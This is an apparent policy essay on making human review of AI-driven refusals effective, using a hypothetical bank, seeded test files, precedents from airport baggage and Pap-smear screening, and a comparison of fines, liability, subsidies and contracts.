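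Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. Adopting these rates would raise employment by 4% but overall welfare by only 0.38%. If those rates were politically impossible, a tax of about 10% on automating tasks that people do comparatively well would raise employment by 1.1%.

Congress has since moved further in the other direction. The 2025 tax act again let firms deduct the full cost of software and equipment immediately. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates the share of a new investment's return that goes to tax over the investment's life. For corporations, the act cut this rate from 20.2% to 1.8% for off-the-shelf software, from 13.3% to 1.8% for custom software, and from 10.8% to 3.3% for equipment. Its method differs from that of Acemoglu and colleagues, so the two sets of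 figures do not form a single trend.

By the same estimates, the rate on firm-specific training is 1.8%, no higher than the rate on software. This weakens the claim in *A Proactive Response to AI-Driven Job Displacement* (Sharfuddin, 2025) that the tax code makes it easier to invest in machines than in the workers who must learn to use them. Any tax bias against workers probably comes from the taxes on their pay.

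Michel disputes that too in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*. A firm deducts wages in the year it pays them, so letting it deduct software at once only treats the two alike. Economists generally think that workers bear most of the employer's payroll tax through lower pay. If so, the tax adds little to the cost of hiring them. Investors also pay tax on dividends and capital gains after the company has paid tax on its profits. Michel concludes that labour and capital bear roughly similar tax burdens.

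The point about deductions is correct about Alder's own tax bill. The point about payroll tax does not settle the matter, because the bank still pays $80 and the officer keeps $60, whoever bears the tax. The harm from that gap depends on how many people it discourages from working, and the evidence on this is mixed, as the dispute over the Earned Income Tax Credit showed.

Even if Acemoglu and colleagues are right, the tax code explains little of Alder's behaviour. If the government abolished all tax on the officers' work and the bank kept the entire saving, the gap between effective and token review would narrow by $5 to $6.50 per file, leaving at least $22. The bank would still have a reason to hurry, because most of the harm from a wrong refusal falls on the applicant. A general tax cut for labour would also subsidise token review.

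Governments could tax AI instead, but Michel objects that a tax on computing power would raise costs at every stage of production that used AI, and that AI companies could move abroad. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* argues that improving the taxation of capital income would probably work better than a new tax on AI alone. Neither approach would specify how carefully a bank must review a file.

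### Paying for what the law could require

A legislature could require effective review without paying for it. Alder's decisions cause the harm, which is a good reason to make its shareholders and customers pay to prevent it. A subsidy spreads that cost across taxpayers, including people the bank has wrongly refused. It may also allow lenders that could not afford to check their decisions to stay in business.

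If the law already requires effective review, a subsidy pays firms for something they must already do. Warner's bill requires its grants to supplement an employer's existing spending rather than replace it, but officials cannot observe what a bank would have spent without the grant. A subsidy could still change behaviour if inspectors rarely enforced the legal duty. But a government that can measure catch rates well enough to pay for them can also set a minimum rate and fine banks that fall below it, which would cost taxpayers much less.

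A duty on every lender also stops careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Anthropic similarly argues that a firm acting alone to slow job losses would lose business to its rivals. A subsidy that covered the whole $28.93 would remove this disadvantage too, but only while the money lasted.

Public money is easier to justify for small firms. A large bank can spread the cost of training, records and test files over 100,000 refusals, while a small lender might stop making the loans that need review. Funding a shared pool of reviewers would help small lenders without paying large banks that can afford their own. Narrow eligibility may also reduce the windfall, which is the share of a subsidy that pays firms for what they would have done anyway. According to FE Week, evaluations put the windfall at about 22% for a British grant to small firms that were new to apprenticeships, compared with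 76% for a broader youth hiring grant.

Services that exist for a public purpose are another reasonable exception. A charity clinic that uses AI to prioritise patients has no shareholders to absorb the cost of review, and a fine would leave it with less money for care. A government that already funds the clinic can add money for review and withhold that money if reviewers miss too many errors.

Temporary support could also help firms prepare for a new duty. Alder would have to recruit and train about 14 officers before any reviews began, and a one-off grant could cover part of that cost. If the government also paid for catch rates, it could cut the payment by a third each year while raising the penalties for poor review. The law should set the end date at the start, though Congress might not keep to it. Congress extended the Work Opportunity Tax Credit thirteen times, and Alder's lobbyists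 would probably ask for extensions too.

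## Checking that the review is real

Fines, contract payments and subsidies can all encourage careful review, but only if someone can tell whether the reviewer did more than sign. Gaube and colleagues judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. An inspector at Alder Bank cannot observe that directly, because nobody has a list of the refusals that were wrong. The inspector has to use indirect measures, and the bank could satisfy most of them without examining any files.

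### Seven measures of review

| Measure | What it detects | Empty compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Time per file | Reviews too short to be real | Officers leave files open while they do other work |
| Override rate | Officers who never disagree with software that makes mistakes | Officers reverse files at random |
| Written reasons | Stock sentences that ignore the facts of the case | Software writes a different reason for each file |
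| Judgment recorded before the officer sees the AI output | Officers who take their answer from the screen | Officers enter "refuse" every time |
| Repeat review by a second person | Errors that the first officer missed | The second officer confirms the first decision unread |
| Outcomes on appeal | Errors that harmed a real applicant | The bank discourages appeals or rejects good ones |
| Seeded cases | The catch rate and the rate of false reversals | Officers learn to recognise the test files |

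Very short review times are good evidence of token review, but long ones are weak evidence of a real one. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent whose work contained hidden mistakes, such as a running total of charges that ignored refunds. Some participants produced evidence that could have revealed the mistake but did not correct it. A log could show that Alder's officer had the van owner's debt record open for ten minutes, but not that she noticed the wrong address on it.

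Banks often ask officers to give a reason only when they override the software. Darapaneni and colleagues would also require a reason when officers agree with it, and would have someone audit a sample of those cases. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* (2026), a comment on Colorado's draft rules, asks for records made at the time of the decision. But a language model can now write a different, plausible reason for each of 100,000 refusals. A reason is more convincing evidence of human review if it includes something the software did not have, such as what the applicant said on the phone.

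Recording a judgment first works only if the officer can't guess what the software decided. Alder's officers review only refusals, so they know the software's decision before they open the file. The bank would have to mix in some applications that the software had approved. An officer who entered "refuse" for nearly all of those too would show that she was not reading them.

In a repeat review, second officers might reread 10% of the refusals the first officers had confirmed. On the earlier figures, about 200 of those 9,700 files would still contain an error, and the second officers would find about 100. If the first officers had been rubber-stamping, the second officers would find nearly 200. The rereading would cost about $194,000 a year in officers' time. The extra corrections would be worth more than that unless both officers overlooked the same errors, for instance because they relied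 on the same bureau record.

Appeals reveal real errors with little work for the inspector. However, a bank may have few successful appeals because it decides well, because its letters give applicants nothing to dispute, or because it rejects appeals that it should accept. Someone outside the bank should therefore decide a sample of the appeals. In the Cigna case, a second company doctor upheld the denial of the vitamin D test, and only an outside reviewer overruled it.

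### Why an override quota fails

A reviewer who never disagrees with software known to make mistakes is probably not reviewing. In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wanted firms to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with an AI system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing how often reviewers override the system with the system's measured error rate. A regulator might be tempted to require a minimum number of overrides.

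The override rate is

*p·c* + (1 − *p*)*·r*,

where *p*, *c* and *r* are again the software's error rate, the catch rate and the false-reversal rate. With Alder's usual figures, the rate is 2.96%. But very different officers can produce the same rate:

| Officers | Errors caught | Correct refusals overturned | Override rate | Harm prevented minus harm caused, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, as assumed earlier | 50% | 1% | 2.96% | $9.04 million |
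| Never wrong when they overrule | 74% | 0% | 2.96% | $14.8 million |
| Reversing files at random | 2.96% | 2.96% | 2.96% | −$2.25 million |

Officers who overturned 2,960 refusals at random would meet a 2.96% quota exactly. They would correct about 118 errors and reverse about 2,842 correct refusals. In practice the bank would probably choose the applicants just below its cut-off, because they are the most likely of those refused to repay. The van owner, with a large unpaid debt in her file, would not be among them.

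### Test images in airport baggage screening

Seeded cases avoid this problem because the tester knows the right answer beforehand and can measure *c* and *r* separately. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces the idea to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that US regulators already require comparable tests of airport screeners and clinical laboratories. It adds that nobody has published such a test of the people who review AI agents' work at the leading AI companies.

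At many airports, the X-ray system occasionally adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports that airports do this to between 1% and 4% of bags. When a screener flags a bag as suspicious, the system immediately reveals whether it added an item. If it did, the screener examines the image again without the fake item, so the real contents still get a proper check. The EU requires extra training for screeners whose detection rate falls below a threshold.

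The fake items also keep screeners alert, because people tend to miss things they rarely find. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading a loan file differs from scanning a picture, so the effect may not be the same size. But Alder's officers would be looking for something even rarer if the software were wrong only 0.4% of the time.

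Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million test images that 728 screeners had seen at one European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores on these images with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. For each standard deviation that a screener scored above average, the odds of passing a covert test were nearly 1.5 times as high. However, screeners found a smaller share of the real items than of the fake ones. If the same is true of loan files, seeded cases are good for comparing officers or years but exaggerate the share of real errors that officers catch.

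Detection rates at the airport rose over the four years. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have remembered the pictures. The airport replaced at least 10% of the pictures each year. The study also could not measure false alarms, so a screener who flagged every bag would have had a perfect score. The system tells screeners when it has not added anything, so they may wrongly relax and assume that the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues therefore want airports to keep running covert tests. A lending regulator could similarly send trained testers to apply for loans, as was done in the undercover visits to tax preparers.

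### Building and hiding a seeded case

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a paper on testing AI judgment in science, recommends establishing the answer independently, keeping a verified copy of the case and then introducing one known change. At Alder, a tester could take an old application from someone who repaid their loan, change the identifying details and check that the software would still approve it. The tester then adds a stranger's unpaid debt, listed at an address where the applicant never lived. If the software now refuses the loan, the tester has a wrong refusal with a known cause. If it still approves the loan, the test is useless because an officer would never see the file.

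The planted errors should resemble the ones the software really makes. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of faces to 801 untrained people. Some were pairs of different people whom commercial face-recognition software would wrongly match. The reviewers missed fewer than 10% of the wrong matches made at a loose security setting. The software makes far fewer mistakes at a strict setting, but the reviewers missed more than 20% of them. Their miss rate also varied nearly twofold across four similarly accurate algorithms.

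Real reviewers might do worse, because the people in this study did not see the software's verdict. The result suggests that Alder should write new test files whenever it changes its software. It also suggests that officers would catch fewer than half of a much better model's errors, which would be harder to spot. Full review of a very accurate system may then be worth even less than calculated earlier.

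To hide the file, the tester submits it like any other application and lets the bank's system assign it to an officer at random. A careful officer may phone the applicant, so someone who knows the story has to answer. She may also look the applicant up at the credit bureau, so the bureau may have to cooperate. Very few people at the bank should know which files are tests. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns that such tests plausibly overstate how much reviewers detect in real work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. *Human review*, audit guidance from the UK regulator ICO, lists a related option called "mystery shopping", in which a firm gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful.

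A test must not affect a real applicant. If the tester planted a debt in the van owner's live application and the officer missed it, the van owner could lose her loan because of the test. The tester should therefore alter only copies. The bank's system has to stop each test file before it leads to a letter, a payment or a report to the credit bureau. The system also has to keep test files out of the data the bank uses to retrain its software and report its lending. Officers spend time on test files too, so the bank needs enough staff to avoid delaying real applicants.

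The tester should include correct refusals among the seeded cases, or officers could get a perfect score by approving everyone. In the face-recognition study, reviewers rejected about a third of the true matches, although the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult pairs. Psychologists often combine the two rates into one measure of how well someone tells right from wrong:

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-reversal rate),

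where *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. Officers who reverse files at random score zero however many they reverse. Alder's careful officers, who catch 50% of errors and overturn 1% of correct refusals, score 0 − (−2.33), or 2.33. To decide what to pay the bank, a government should still count the two rates separately, because the two mistakes do different amounts of harm.

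### How many test files a bank needs

To estimate a catch rate *c* to within a margin *m* with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *c*(1 − *c*) / *m*²

files that contain an error. For a catch rate near 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 files. This is enough for the bank as a whole. But Alder's 25,000 hours of review take about 14 full-time officers, so testing each of them this precisely would take about 1,340 files a year.

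Those tests would cost about $134,000, or 7% of what Alder spends on review, if each file takes an hour to prepare and 15 minutes of an officer's time. Adding an equal number of correct refusals would double the cost. The bank could then measure its overall rate of false reversals to within about half a percentage point, but it could not measure any one officer's rate precisely.

Even 96 files are too few to rank officers fairly. If all 14 officers caught half of the errors over the long run, there would still be about a 30% chance that at least one scored below 40% in a given year. Buser and colleagues measure reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, and recommend that it be at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual. At the airport they studied, reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 test images per screener, and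 reaching 0.9 took 481. Alder could combine two or three years of results before acting on an officer's score.

An inspector who only wants to know whether anyone reads the files can plant far fewer errors, such as one in each of ten files. Officers who catch half of the errors would miss all ten only about once in a thousand tests, while token reviewers, who catch 2%, would do so about 82% of the time. If each file took an hour to prepare, the roughly 830 hours that Colorado funded for its law's first year would cover tests of about 80 lenders.

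Seeded cases may also help keep officers alert when the software is very accurate. If the error rate were 0.4% and each officer received 96 planted errors a year, she would see an error about every two working days instead of every eight.

### What smear screening did about rushed reviewers

In a cervical smear (Pap) test, a laboratory screener searches a slide for abnormal cells that could become cancer. Most slides are normal, so a screener who hardly looks will usually be right. In November 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* exposed "Pap mills", cheap laboratories whose screeners had an incentive to rush. Some laboratories paid by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day (Paxton 2010, *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*). Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988.

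Under current US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours. Examining 100 must take at least eight hours, an average of just under five minutes each, and someone who screens for only four hours may examine at most 50. This limit is an absolute maximum, and laboratories may not use it as a performance target. A supervisor sets each screener's individual limit based on their past accuracy and reassesses it at least every six months.

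Before the laboratory reports the results, a qualified colleague must also re-examine at least 10% of the cases that screeners consider negative. These include randomly chosen cases and cases from patients at higher risk. If a patient turns out to have cancer or a serious abnormality, the laboratory rechecks any of her normal slides it still has from the previous five years.

Screeners and the doctors who read slides also take a proficiency test each year, normally on ten slides, with a pass mark of 90%. Anyone who fails must retake it. Those who fail repeatedly get further training and have their slides rechecked, and are eventually barred from examining smears until they have had more education. National testing did not start until 2005.

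No trial has isolated the effect of these rules, so the evidence is mostly expert opinion. Ann Moriarty, who chaired the College of American Pathologists' cytopathology committee, told Paxton that quality had improved since 1988 and credited much of the improvement to the workload limits and repeat reviews. Moriarty also cited studies in which screeners found fewer abnormalities as their workload rose, but said officials had chosen the original limit without scientific backing. California allows only 80 slides a day, and Wadsworth Center's *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026) would set the same limit for gynecologic slides in New York.

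Moriarty thought the proficiency test had mainly made people better at taking the test. Its slides have to be unusually clear, because laboratories across the country must agree on the right answer. Another pathologist, Michael Henry, thought the first round had removed some people who should not have been screening, but that later rounds might do little. Screeners also know when they are being tested, whereas a hidden seeded case measures how they work on an ordinary day.

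The limits have weaknesses too. Robert Bredt, who inspected laboratories, estimated that 95% to 99% of screeners had the maximum as their personal limit, and he had never seen a laboratory notice on its own that someone had exceeded a limit. When machines began to pick out suspicious parts of each slide, regulators raised the maximum to as many as 200 slides a day. A slide counts as half if the screener finds nothing in those parts, but as one and a half if she must examine all of it. Alder could similarly count a file that needs a phone call as two, so that an officer with a doubt does not fall behind.

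| Smear-screening rule | Equivalent at Alder |
|---|---|
| At most 100 slides in a day of at least eight hours | At most 32 files in eight hours |
| Individual limits, reset every six months | Fewer files for officers who miss more errors |
| Second look at 10% of negative cases before results go out | Second officer rereads 10% of confirmed refusals before the letters go out |
| Five-year recheck after a serious finding | Recheck of past refusals when an appeal reveals a new kind of error |
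| Rescreening of every slide from a day when someone exceeded the limit | Fresh review of every file from such a day |

A daily limit also does not stop someone from losing concentration during the day. The EU lets baggage screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although researchers know little about how performance changes over those 20 minutes, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*.

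### Who should do the checking

If Alder chose and paid its own auditor, the auditor would have a reason to conclude that all was well. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Gujarat's heavily polluting plants had to hire a private firm each year to measure their emissions. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), which for most plants was less than an honest audit would have cost.

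The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Independent engineers took their own measurements to check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'.

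Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

The new system reduced such false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement was not only due to using better firms. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

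The researchers introduced all of these changes together, so nobody knows how much each one contributed. The regulator also had power over the plants, and had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment. Honest audits might achieve less under a regulator that rarely acts on them. Gujarat approved changes to its system in 2012, according to the research funder 3ie, and in 2015 began requiring that auditors be assigned at random, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

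A lending regulator could copy most of this. Each lender would pay into a common fund based on how many applications it refused, and the regulator would assign the auditors and set their fees. The rechecks would need some adjustment, because an auditor could please a bank simply by using easy test files, without falsifying anything. A second team should therefore examine a random share of each auditor's files to see whether the official answers are right and whether the errors in them are as hard to find as the software's real errors.

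### Protecting reviewers

Checking reviewers can turn into constant surveillance. Testing a sample of an officer's decisions reveals more about her judgment than recording her keystrokes or filming her face, and it intrudes less. Alder needs to log which records an officer opened and when, but it has no good reason to track her mouse movements. It should tell officers that test files exist and how it scores them, as airports do. Individual scores can go to whoever runs training, and the regulator can get figures for the whole bank.

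Officers should be able to see and dispute their results, because a badly built test file may have more than one reasonable answer. California's SB 947 will also require firms to have other evidence if they use automated scores to discipline someone.

Reviewers who disagree with the software need protection from their managers. The ICO's guidance calls for manageable caseloads and for independent reviewers who can influence senior decisions. A measured catch rate can help a slow but careful officer defend herself. Debby Day had no such figure when Cigna told her to work faster. Officers also need a way to report an impossible quota to someone outside the bank.

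Alder should not punish an officer just because a loan she approved went bad. Suppose she overturns ten refusals, each with a 30% chance of being wrong. On average, seven of her reversals will be mistakes, costing $7,000 in total, but the other three will prevent $15,000 of harm. A manager who counted only the defaults would conclude that she had poor judgment.

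## Choosing and combining the instruments

Once a regulator can measure how many errors Alder Bank's officers catch, it could fine the bank for a low catch rate, pay it for a high one, write the rate into a contract, or let refused applicants use the rate in court. The choice depends first on whether the people the bank harms could make the bank careful without the regulator's help.

### Whether lawsuits could do the job

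Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares the two approaches on four points:

- whether the firm or the authority knows more about the risk;
- whether the firm could pay for all the harm it might do;
- whether anyone would sue;
- what each approach costs to run.

Liability does best when the firm knows more, can pay and expects a lawsuit. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the first three points into symbols. A firm spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of doing harm *h*. If it does harm, the victim sues with probability *q*. A firm with assets *y* therefore minimises

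*x* + *p*(*x*)·*q*·min(*h*, *y*),

although society would want it to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)·*h*. It takes too little care if *q* is below 1 or if *y* is below *h*. A regulator can avoid this by requiring a level of care. But it doesn't know each firm's *h*, so it sets one standard that suits a firm of average risk, which is too strict for some and too lax for others.

Using both a standard and liability is usually best in this model. The regulator can set a lower standard than it would without liability, because riskier firms will exceed it to avoid paying damages. If lawsuits are rare enough, though, no firm exceeds the standard, and liability adds nothing.

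Alder is close to that position if only 3% of wrongly refused applicants recover their losses. Raising its catch rate from 30% to 50% would save the bank $1.20 per file in damages, which buys less than a minute of an officer's time. A regulator therefore shouldn't set a low minimum and hope that lawsuits will push banks above it. But Shavell assumes that every firm obeys the standard, and a real bank may not. Even small expected damages can then help by adding to the fine.

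### Setting a price or a minimum

A regulator can require a minimum amount of review, or it can put a price on review and let each bank decide how much to do. The price may be a payment for each percentage point of the catch rate or a charge for each point missed. As Pizer explains in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*, a price fixes what firms will spend on the last unit of review but leaves the total amount of review uncertain. A required quantity does the opposite.

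If the regulator knew every bank's costs, both methods would give the same result. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, works out which does better when it doesn't. The advantage of a price is approximately

*Δ* = *σ*²(*B*″ + *C*″) / (2*C*″²).

Here *σ*² is the variance of the cost of one more unit, as the regulator estimates it. *C*″ measures how quickly that cost rises with each unit. *B*″ measures how quickly the benefit of another unit changes, and is negative if each unit is worth less than the last. A price is better when *Δ* is positive, which happens when costs curve more sharply than benefits.

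At Alder, each point of the catch rate prevents $2 of harm per file, whether it is the tenth or the fiftieth, so *B*″ is zero and the formula favours a price. Suppose the regulator thinks that one more point costs $2 per file at a bank that already catches 50% of errors, but it actually costs $1.50 at some banks and $2.50 at others. At every bank, the cost of one more point rises by 5 cents with each point gained. At a price of $2 per point, the first group would go up to 60% and the second would stop at 40%. In both groups, the price would produce a net benefit $2.50 per file higher than a rule requiring every bank to reach 50%.

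Review time is different because another minute may be worth little until the officer has time to open the debt record or phone the applicant, and little again once she has done so. Weitzman prefers setting a quantity to setting a price when the benefit of one more unit changes this sharply. A minimum review time also fits a second case he gives for quantities, in which an inspector can easily check whether a firm has reached some level but can't easily measure how far it has gone.

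There are also two reasons for caution about a price on the catch rate. First, if a bank can catch more errors simply by hiring more officers at the same wage, each extra error caught costs about the same, and a small mistake in the price can greatly change how much review the bank chooses. With the subsidy calculated earlier, Alder would choose effective review at 61 cents a point and token review at 60. Second, review may be most valuable at the banks where it costs most. If the banks with the most complicated files also make the most mistakes, a single price will lead them to cut back on review where it is worth most.

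A regulator should therefore start with a minimum catch rate. It can add a payment for exceeding that minimum once a few years of tests have shown how much doing so costs. The case for a payment is stronger when there are many lenders whose costs differ for unrelated reasons.

### The four instruments compared

| Instrument | What the authority must observe | Who pays | Typical evasion | When the AI becomes more accurate |
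|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Whether reviewers examine files | The firm and its customers | Token review | Still requires review that no longer pays, unless someone revises it |
| Liability | The harm and its cause, plus the firm's care under negligence | The firm or its insurer | Refusal letters that give applicants nothing to dispute | Expected damages fall with the number of errors |
| Public contract | Reviewers' results on the agency's files | Taxpayers | Careful work for the agency only | The agency can change the terms at renewal |
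| Subsidy | Reviewers' results, and what the firm would have done anyway | Taxpayers | Claims for existing review | Still pays for review that no longer pays, unless someone revises it |

### Why one mix will not suit every decision

Shavell's questions have different answers in lending, health insurance and employment. The choice of instruments also depends on what the firm gains or loses when a reviewer corrects a mistake.

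| | Consumer loan refusals | An insurer's medical denials | Dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can recognise a mistake | The applicant, if the letter gives reasons; the regulator, by using seeded cases | The patient's doctor or an outside one | The employee and her colleagues |
| Can the firm pay? | Banks can, some start-ups can't | Usually | Large employers can |
| Would anyone sue? | Rarely | Rarely, and often for little more than the claim | More often, if the law allows it |
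| Cost of a lawsuit | High compared with the loss | High compared with an outside opinion | More reasonable, since the loss is large |
| Effect of correcting a mistake | The bank gains a borrower | The insurer pays the claim | The employer keeps a worker |
| Main instrument | A tested legal duty | Outside review | Liability and a hearing |

### Consumer lending

For Alder, the main instrument should be a legal duty to reach a minimum catch rate, with a fine for falling short. Applicants should also be able to recover their actual losses and legal fees. Contract terms can cover government-funded loans, and public money can help small lenders share reviewers.

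Effective review costs Alder $28.93 more per file than token review. If 3% of wrongly refused applicants recover their losses, the additional errors it catches save the bank $2.88 per file in damages, and the fine has to supply the remaining $26.05. With a penalty of $500 for each token review, the bank must expect at least a

$26.05 / $500 ≈ 5.2%

chance of paying it, compared with 5.8% if nobody could sue. Lawsuits at this rate do little to deter the bank, though they compensate some applicants and show the regulator what kinds of mistakes occur. If clearer refusal letters raised the share who recover to 10%, damages would contribute $9.60 per file and the necessary chance would fall to 3.9%.

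Seeded cases could make the chance much higher than that. Suppose the regulator tests a quarter of lenders each year with 96 wrongly refused files and sets the pass mark at 40%. A bank that uses token review would almost certainly fail, so a fine of about $104 for each refusal that year would be enough. A bank whose officers catch half of the errors would fail by chance only about once in 40 tests.

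Using two instruments also offers some protection if a court strikes one down. LawFuel, a legal news site, considers it unclear whether Colorado's law would survive a claim that federal law overrides it.

The strongest objection to this mix is that it requires spending on officers when better data might prevent more errors for less money. If the van owner applies to five lenders, five officers have to find the same mistake in her bureau file. Strict liability alone would let each bank choose the cheapest remedy, but at a 3% recovery rate, banks would have little reason to choose any. It would be better to relax the duty for any bank that gets its error rate low enough, whatever method it uses.

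### An insurer's medical denials

A health insurer has more to lose from careful review. Suppose its software and reviewers perform like Alder's, and each denied treatment costs $3,000. Compared with token review, careful review makes the insurer pay $57.60 more per file in valid claims and $28.80 more in claims it doesn't owe. Adding $19.33 for the reviewer's time brings the total to $105.73, and the actual figure would be higher because doctors cost more than loan officers. A $500 fine would deter the insurer from token review only if the chance of paying it were above 21%.

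Damages don't solve this either. Under US federal law, patients in employers' health plans can generally recover only the benefit they were denied, perhaps with legal fees. An insurer that wrongly denies a claim therefore risks little more than paying what it already owed.

It is also hard to fix the incentive by charging the insurer for each denial that an outsider overturns. If outside doctors overturned a quarter of the wrong denials, the insurer would have to lose about $22,000 on each overturned denial, including the claim itself, before careful review saved it money. Taking some of the decisions away from the insurer is simpler.

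Before a patient is treated, a doctor at the insurer should examine each proposed denial individually. An independent doctor should then decide any case in which delay could do serious harm, along with a random sample of the rest. Insurers would pay these independent doctors through a common fund and would have to accept their decisions. Most US health plans must already offer outside review of medical denials, but patients usually have to ask for it. After treatment, a wrong denial mainly costs the patient money, so reviewing appeals and a random sample may be enough.

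Critics can fairly object that this would raise premiums. If checking a denial costs more than a cheap test, the insurer will pay for the test even when the patient doesn't need it. That may be sensible for a single claim, and the insurer can still look for clinics that order far more of these tests than others and examine their claims together. For expensive treatments, an outside opinion costs little compared with the harm a wrong denial can do.

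### Dismissing employees

Dismissals are harder to test, because nobody can invent an employee with three years of service. A regulator also knows little about what counts as good work in each job. But the employee knows she has lost her job, often knows whether the stated reason is true, and has lost enough for a lawyer to consider her case. Shavell's criteria favour liability in these conditions.

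Suppose one in ten of the dismissals that an employer's software recommends is a mistake that would cost the employee $30,000. A hearing where the employee can answer the evidence takes five hours of staff time, which costs $400, and hearings reveal half of the mistakes. Ignoring correct dismissals that are wrongly reversed, each hearing prevents an average of $1,500 of harm. If 30% of wrongly dismissed employees recovered their losses from the employer, each hearing would save the employer an average of $450, more than the hearing costs. The employer would then have a financial reason to hold hearings even without fines or damages beyond the actual harm.

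The law should therefore require a hearing before the dismissal takes effect and let the employee sue if the employer relied on false information. Most American workers can't sue on that ground, because employers can generally dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't prohibit. Colorado's law covers dismissals, but only the attorney general can enforce it. The legislature also exempted opinions, predictions and scores from the right to correct personal data. An employee could require her employer to correct a false record of a missed shift, but not a performance score.

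Employers could avoid the claim by leaving dismissals to supervisors' hunches, which may be less fair than software and leave less evidence. A legislature could prevent this by applying the same rule to every dismissal for conduct or performance. That would be a much larger change to employment law, and it might make some employers more reluctant to hire. A legislature that wants to regulate only software has to accept that some employers will stop using it for dismissals.

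### When instruments get in each other's way

A bank that passes the regulator's tests will ask for immunity from lawsuits. If a 40% catch rate earned full immunity, Alder could leave 2,400 wrong refusals a year uncorrected and owe the applicants nothing. Colorado avoids this problem because complying with its AI law is no defence under other laws. Passing a test could still protect a bank from extra damages meant to punish carelessness, as in the safe harbour proposed earlier.

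Subsidies can also overlap with the other instruments, since a bank doesn't need to be paid for review that fines and damages already make worthwhile. A government that combines a subsidy with liability instead of a fine should at least subtract the expected damages from the payment. It would then need to pay about 54 cents for each point of the catch rate instead of 60, saving about $300,000 a year.

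Insurance can weaken the incentives created by fines as well as damages. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful when insurers can observe their care, and less careful when they can't. Requiring firms to hold more assets is an alternative, but it can keep small lenders out of the market even when their loans are worth having.

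An insurer that doesn't audit firms also penalises good ones. In an illustration by Bauer, a firm with skilled reviewers keeps 49% of the gain from guaranteeing its work if the insurer never audits and charges everyone in the profession the same rate, compared with 97% if the insurer always audits. Colorado's law bars developers and deployers from using contracts to shift the cost of their own unlawful discrimination to each other, but lets them insure against it. A law on human review should bar insurance for fines.

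A government agency will discover only a few of the token reviews under its contract, so it may want the contract to set the penalty at many times the loss. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, warns that common-law courts may refuse to enforce such a multiple if its only purpose is to make up for the difficulty of proof. The agency can avoid the problem by tying payment to the catch rate, or by relying on a statute such as the False Claims Act for the multiple.

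### Revising the rule as the software improves

Weitzman points out that a government has to live with its choice of instrument until it revises that choice. On Alder's figures, reviewing every refusal stops being worthwhile when the software's error rate falls to about 1.2%. But a law shouldn't fix that break-even rate, because it also depends on the share of errors that officers catch. If a better model's remaining errors were harder to spot and officers caught only 30% of them, the break-even rate would be about 2%.

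An outside auditor could check a random 2,000 refusals each year, thoroughly enough to establish the right answers. At an hour each, this would cost $160,000 and would measure an error rate near 1.2% to within about half a percentage point. The regulator could then apply a schedule like this one:

| Measured error rate | What Alder reviews | Net value of reviewing every refusal, per year |
|---|---|---|
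| Above 1.5% | Every refusal | More than $0.76 million |
| 0.9% to 1.5% | The same share as last year | Between −$0.74 million and $0.77 million |
| Below 0.9% | The 10,000 riskiest refusals, a random 1,000 of the others, and every appeal | A loss of more than $0.74 million |

The middle band stops the bank from hiring and dismissing officers whenever the estimate moves slightly. It has little downside, because full review near the break-even rate does almost as much harm as good. The regulator should recalculate the thresholds each year from the latest catch rate.

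Colorado's law requires developers to tell deployers about updates that are likely to affect a system's output or performance. Such a notice should trigger a new test without waiting for the annual audit, as should a jump in successful appeals.

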